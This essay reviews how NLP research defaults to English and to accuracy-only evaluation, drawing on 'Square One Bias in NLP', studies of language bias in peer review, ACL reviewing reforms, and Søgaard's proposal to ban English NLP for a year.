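Privacy and tracing conflict almost by definition. Differential privacy requires that removing any one training example change the probabilities of the model's outputs only slightly. An output can be traced to one example only if removing that example affects the output much more than removing any other would. Rust and Søgaard prove that strengthening one of these properties weakens the other.

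Privacy and equal performance across languages are compatible in principle. The argument for this assumes a model that learns from perfectly matched translations and represents every sentence identically in all languages. Such a model treats the languages equally, and no single version of a sentence stands out. Real models don't meet these conditions, so the argument doesn't give a practical way to achieve both.

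They then trained a multilingual model on two tasks, without privacy and at five privacy levels, and measured how similarly it represented translations of the same sentence. Similarity was highest without privacy, second highest under the strictest privacy, and lowest in between. A study that compared only "private" with "not private" would miss the dip in the middle, so even testing every yes-or-no combination can be too coarse. This differs from the problem in the formula, where a study misses something because it never changes two factors together.

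### Square one as a scientific control

Ruder and colleagues argue that a technique that helps in one set of circumstances may not help in another. They also acknowledge the case for square one. Researchers learn what a technique does by comparing a system with and without it while keeping everything else the same, and starting from a shared, familiar system saves work and lets them compare results. Ideally, the paper argues, researchers would test a technique in as many circumstances as possible. When that isn't feasible, it says, the field learns more from a random set of relevant circumstances than from always returning to the same one.

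Their reply still allows controlled comparisons. For example, a researcher can test the same Hindi system before and after compression. In the formula, that comparison estimates b1 + b12, while the same comparison in English estimates b1. Averaging over many randomly chosen circumstances also estimates what a technique does in general, whereas running more experiments in English only makes the estimate for English more precise.

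Comparing studies by different teams can mislead readers. Suppose one team had tested how compression affects the larger Gemma model in English, and another had tested how it affects Qwen 3.5 4B in Arabic. Going by Soualhi's scores, the first would report a loss of 4.3 points and the second a loss of 2.7, and a reader might conclude that compression harms Arabic less than English. But Arabic lost more than English in both models, with a difference of 7.1 points in Gemma and 2.9 in Qwen. The comparison between teams mixes the effect of the language with that of the model.

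Researchers choose models they know and languages that have data, so the same confusions would recur across studies. If they chose at random, enough studies would average these accidents out.

A factorial design deals with this better. One team chooses a few factors and runs their combinations, keeping everything else the same. With four yes-or-no factors, 11 well-chosen combinations out of the 16 are enough to estimate the baseline, the four separate effects and all six interactions between pairs, if interactions among three or more factors are negligible. Each run also contributes to several estimates.

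A factorial experiment need not take many resources. Soualhi, an independent researcher, could cover all 64 combinations of four models, eight languages and two levels of precision because quantizing a published model requires no new training. But a team can only plan for factors it has thought of, and few would have guessed how much the wording of a prompt matters. The two approaches would work well together if each team ran a small factorial experiment and different teams chose different models, languages and prompts.

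## Reviewing, the proposed remedies and the response

*Square One Bias in NLP* argues that the way conferences are organised discourages work such as factorial experiments. Authors submit a paper to one area, such as question answering, and the conference sends it to reviewers recruited for that area. If the paper makes a question-answering system both faster and fairer, these specialists may not see the value of either improvement, so authors do better to concentrate on what reviewers in the area already value. Conferences also group talks by area, so researchers mostly hear from people who work on the same things.

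The other explanations concern extra work and commercial incentives. Researchers who leave square one lose its ready-made datasets, baselines and published results, so they have to build replacements and then persuade reviewers that the effort was worthwhile. Companies have reason to concentrate on languages with many users. If customers are happy with an accurate system that nobody can inspect, its developers can put off work on interpretability and fairness. But companies do care about speed, which fits the finding that efficiency was the most common of the four dimensions at ACL 2021.

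In *Should We Ban English NLP for a Year?*, Søgaard (2022) used a simulation to show how commercial neglect can reinforce itself. The simulated product started with 55 users, only five of them from a minority group. A simple classifier learned from the users' data, and each group then gained new users in proportion to how well the classifier worked for it. The gap in performance between the groups widened over time. The result depends heavily on the assumption about growth, and the data were artificial, but the simulation is a fair answer to a company that expects a neglected group to catch up as the product spreads. Søgaard also blames prestige, since even the ACL's online ranking of part-of-speech taggers used an English test set.

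These explanations are compatible. Cost and commerce explain why researchers stay with English, but the explanation based on areas also predicts that reviewers will mark a paper down for adding something from another area. Later conference data can partly test this prediction.

### The recommendations and the cost of breadth

Ruder and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely evaluate fairness, efficiency and interpretability alongside performance, which would require new benchmarks and tools. They would replace separate conference tracks with a checklist on which authors mark the dimensions their paper contributes to, so that organisers can choose reviewers with the right mix of expertise. They also ask reviewers and chairs to prioritise papers that depart from square one in several dimensions.

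This reflects their view that a researcher should aspire to cover as many dimensions as possible. They expect this to make people think harder about the effects of their work, give later studies more to build on and spread ideas between specialisms. They admit that such research may be cumbersome now, but believe incentives and support could make it much easier.

How much easier depends on the combination. Timing a compressed model in a second language takes little extra work, but testing its fairness there can be a research project in itself, as *Fairness in Language Models Beyond English* (Ramesh, Sitaram and Choudhury, 2023) explains. The survey found few or no datasets for measuring fairness in Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, each of which has tens or hundreds of millions of speakers. Translating an English test is a poor substitute because prejudices differ between societies. A test written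 for the United States is unlikely to cover caste, and even India and Nepal differ in how they name and represent castes. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that nobody can build fairness datasets for every language and culture, and that the field needs methods that rely less on them.

Interpretability had a similar problem. When Ruder and colleagues wrote the paper, they knew of human-made reference explanations for testing interpretability methods only in English. Anyone who wanted to combine interpretability with multilinguality in this way would have had to create the data first.

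Breadth can also leave less time for depth. Ruder and colleagues praise a study of gender bias by González and others that used a kind of reflexive pronoun English doesn't have. The idea came from knowing how particular languages work, and a researcher who had to divide the same effort among efficiency and interpretability as well might never have had it. The ambition makes more sense for the field as a whole than for each researcher. A paper on one language can contribute as much as a paper on thirty, and different papers can cover different combinations of concerns.

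### How reviewers treat papers on other languages

The recommendations ask reviewers to favour breadth, so it matters how reviewers already treat papers that cover different numbers of languages. Barkhordar and colleagues studied language-of-study bias, which means judging a paper by the language it studies rather than by its merit relative to its stated scope. If a paper on Korean word structure makes no claims about other languages, a reviewer who asks for English results is biased, but the request is fair if the paper claims its method works for any language. The bias can also be positive, as when a reviewer praises a paper merely for studying a neglected language.

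NLP researchers labelled 529 passages from reviews. At least three of them read each passage, with access to the full papers. They found 73 cases of negative bias and 17 of positive bias. Barkhordar and colleagues then tested six language models against these labels and used the best one to classify 15,645 reviews of the 7,906 papers they had sorted by language.

| Languages studied | Reviews | Any bias | Negative bias |
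|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 12,125 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| One other language | 676 | 14.8% | 10.5% |
| Several, named | 1,913 | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| Several, not named | 595 | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Negative bias was about 30 times as common in reviews of papers on a single non-English language as in reviews of papers on English. It was almost absent from reviews of papers whose authors called them multilingual without naming the languages. The model was given only the title, the abstract and the review, so it may have missed some cases among these multilingual papers. But if the difference is real, reviewers are giving authors a reason to leave their languages unnamed, which breaks Bender's rule.

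All these percentages depend on the model's labels. On the hand-labelled passages, which the researchers chose to include difficult cases, the model missed bias more often than it flagged bias wrongly. Such errors would affect the comparison mainly if they varied by language, for instance if the model were more likely to flag bias when an abstract mentions Bengali. The public reviews are also mostly of accepted papers, so if biased reviews lead to rejections, the true rates are higher.

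Papers on other languages may also be more likely to present new datasets, and reviews of dataset papers contained negative bias more often (2.2%) than reviews of papers on models (0.7%). But this threefold difference is too small to explain the thirtyfold gap between English and other languages. That gap is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

In the hand-labelled set, 62% of the negative cases were demands for generality that the authors had never claimed. One reviewer wanted a paper about Korean to test its method on Japanese too. Another 16% played down the value of the work, for example because few people speak the language, 12% questioned why the authors had chosen it, and 9% treated English results as the proper standard of proof. (These percentages fit 74 cases and not 73, perhaps because one passage counted twice.)

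This is good evidence for the complaint that authors have a harder time when they work on languages other than English. It is also a reason not to tell reviewers to prioritise breadth, because the most common unfair remark is already a demand for more languages. A sound study of Korean alone would be especially vulnerable to that demand, since the count of ACL 2021 papers did not include studies of just one non-English language as departures from square one.

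The conflict extends to papers on English. The model classified 43 reviews of these papers as negatively biased, and in about 40 of them the reviewer demanded generality. A reviewer's request for Finnish results in an English-only paper is consistent with Ruder and colleagues' argument, but Barkhordar and colleagues would count it as bias if the paper makes no claims about other languages.

Barkhordar and colleagues suggest that guidelines should require reviewers to judge a paper against its stated scope. This would resolve most of the conflict if reviewers applied the rule evenly. A paper that presents a general method for sentiment analysis but tests it only on English would have to add languages or narrow its claim, while a paper whose stated scope is Korean could test only on Korean.

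### Matching reviewers to papers

*Program Chairs’ Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023) describes a conference that tried something close to the proposed checklist. ACL 2023 kept its tracks, but authors also stated what types of contribution their paper made, such as efficiency or interpretability, and which languages it targeted. The organisers tried to match reviewers to papers by area, contribution and language. In a post before the conference, they gave the example of a question-answering paper whose main contribution is efficiency. It might do badly in the question-answering track, but reviewers in a separate efficiency track might know little about question answering.

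Matching reviewers to papers becomes harder with each added criterion. The report's counts imply that, among reviews with matching information, 87% of those for papers on English came from someone who matched both the area and the type of contribution. For papers on other languages, only 41% came from someone who matched the area, the type of contribution and the language.

Matching reviewers to papers by language seems worthwhile. Reviewers who knew the language were 11 percentage points more likely to rate the paper as sound than reviewers who didn't. Oddly, the reviewers who didn't know it were slightly more likely to report high confidence in their reviews. Authors complained less about reviewers who knew the language, but the overall effect of language matching on complaints was not statistically significant.

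The acceptance rates partly test the claim that areas penalise mixed papers. ACL 2023 had no efficiency track, yet it accepted 50.3% of papers with an efficiency contribution and 46.6% of the others. Outside the interpretability track, it accepted 51.6% of papers that listed interpretability or model analysis as a contribution and 45.2% of the rest. If reviewers disliked additions from other specialisms, these papers should have fared worse than the rest. But the new matching system may have produced this result, and Rogers and colleagues say they can't separate its effect on efficiency papers from a general rise in interest in the topic. Authors also chose their own labels, and some may have ticked a box for a minor part of the paper.

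Studying a language other than English had no significant effect on acceptance either. This is compatible with the high rate of biased reviews, because the chairs who make the decision read several reviews, and an unfair remark in one may not lead to rejection. The statistical model also treated authors' complaints about reviews as a separate factor. If papers on other languages were accepted less often because they received unfair reviews, the model could have attributed part of that effect to the complaints.

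ACL 2023 also tried to discourage weak arguments by giving reviewers a list of 14 poor reasons for rejecting a paper, such as its failure to beat the best existing score, and by letting authors flag problems with the reviews they received. Authors flagged 12.9% of reviews, most often for stock objections such as "not novel" or "too simple". The conference's tutorial for reviewers, *ACL’23 Peer Review Process*, warned that the same approach may get a different reception when tested on English than on another language.

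These reforms resemble what Ruder and colleagues wanted, but the ideas are older than their paper. Rogers and colleagues trace the contribution types to a classification from the COLING conference in 2018 and the list of weak arguments to EMNLP 2020. The similarity suggests that several people had noticed the same problems, but it isn't evidence that the paper led to the changes.

### Current rules and the shortage of reviewers

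ACL Rolling Review now combines the two systems. Its call for papers still requires authors to choose one topic area to help find reviewers. The areas include efficiency, interpretability and multilingualism, as well as ethics, bias and fairness. Authors can also mark one or more of 11 contribution types, including efficiency, interpretability and work for settings with little data. Fairness is not a contribution type, so someone who submits a faster and fairer translation system to the translation area can mark efficiency but not fairness.

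Barkhordar and colleagues point out that ACL Rolling Review's guidelines warn reviewers against dismissing a paper because its authors tested only on a language other than English. Since December 2023, every paper has also needed a limitations section, which gives authors a regular place to admit that they tested only on English.

The larger obstacle to a full checklist may be a shortage of reviewers. ACL Rolling Review (2026) reported about 17,000 submissions in May 2026 and described a reviewing crisis, with submissions growing far faster than reviewing capacity. Since October 2026 it has limited the number of papers it reviews. ACL 2023 handled fewer than 5,000 submissions and still couldn't find a full match for most reviews of papers on other languages. Finding an expert on each dimension of a paper is likely to be harder now.

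### Søgaard's proposal for a year without English

Later in 2022, Søgaard went much further than the joint paper. He argued that the dominance of English widens inequality between people who speak it and those who don't, and he borrowed three possible measures from climate policy. The ACL could cap research on English and give laboratories tradable quotas. It could tax research on English through higher conference fees, lower review scores or exclusion from awards. Or it could ban English for a year, much as cities hold car-free Sundays, by automatically rejecting papers on English from its conferences. Søgaard thought the ban might be the least intrusive and bureaucratic of the three. ACL 2022 had accepted 702 papers, and he reasoned that 702 papers on other languages would be a big step.

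Søgaard rejects several common defences of the present situation. One is that laboratories should be free to choose their topics; he replies that ethics rules already limit what researchers may publish. A second is that other languages lack data; he replies that GPT-2, an early large language model, learned from 40 gigabytes of text, and that at least the 100 biggest languages have that much. This reply is weaker now because newer models use far more text. It is also stronger for raw text than for labelled test sets, although he points out that many languages have some of those too. He accepts only the defence of special need, such as the need for tools that simplify text for people with dyslexia.

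Søgaard also considers how a ban could go wrong. Researchers might run their favourite English dataset through a translation program. He expects some to do so but thinks many would use or create original data, because the field knows the flaws of translated datasets. A ban might also hurt students more than professors, since students have less time to adapt. He suspects that most doctoral students would adapt faster than industry laboratories, but suggests giving each institution a small allowance for English if many would lose out.

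The proposal would change which languages researchers study, but it would not necessarily produce the combinations that the joint paper calls for. A Chinese sentiment classifier built only for accuracy would comply with the ban and still contribute to none of the four dimensions. Lowering the review scores of papers on English would make language-of-study bias official policy, but against English. Søgaard admits that his paper is "all words, no action" and presents the measures as a start for discussion.

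### What later papers took from the argument

Søgaard's essay cites the joint paper only as one source for the share of NLP research devoted to English. The citation relies on the paper's count, so it doesn't depend on whether the dimensions interact.

Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) cite the Square One paper twice in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*. They first cite its figure of 6.3% for work on fairness and bias, but describe this as a share of the literature in 2022, when it is a share of the talks at ACL 2021. In their limitations section, they acknowledge that they tested only on English, agree with Ruder and colleagues that the dominance of English in fairness research is unfortunate, and say that they are working on multilingual benchmarks. Because Søgaard is an author of both papers, this is not independent support. It does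 show how strong the default of testing only on English is, since even someone who had criticised it published a fairness study that used only English.

The study's main result also raises a problem for the list of dimensions. Cabello and colleagues distinguish between association bias and empirical fairness, which researchers often treat as the same thing. Association bias is a model's tendency to link a group with certain ideas, such as women with nursing. Empirical fairness means that the model works equally well for different groups of users.

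In a thought experiment, people in the south often use the word "northern" as a complaint, while northerners never use it. Removing the word's negative association from a model would make it worse at recognising southerners' complaints and would not help northerners who use the model. Cabello and colleagues then measured biased associations and differences in performance between groups in 13 language models, and found no clear relationship between the two. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a modest correlation, but the thought experiment is enough to show that reducing a biased association doesn't always make a model work better for the people it concerns. *Square One Bias in NLP* counts both properties under "fairness and bias", so a paper could get credit on that dimension for reducing stereotypes even if the model worked no better for the people they describe.
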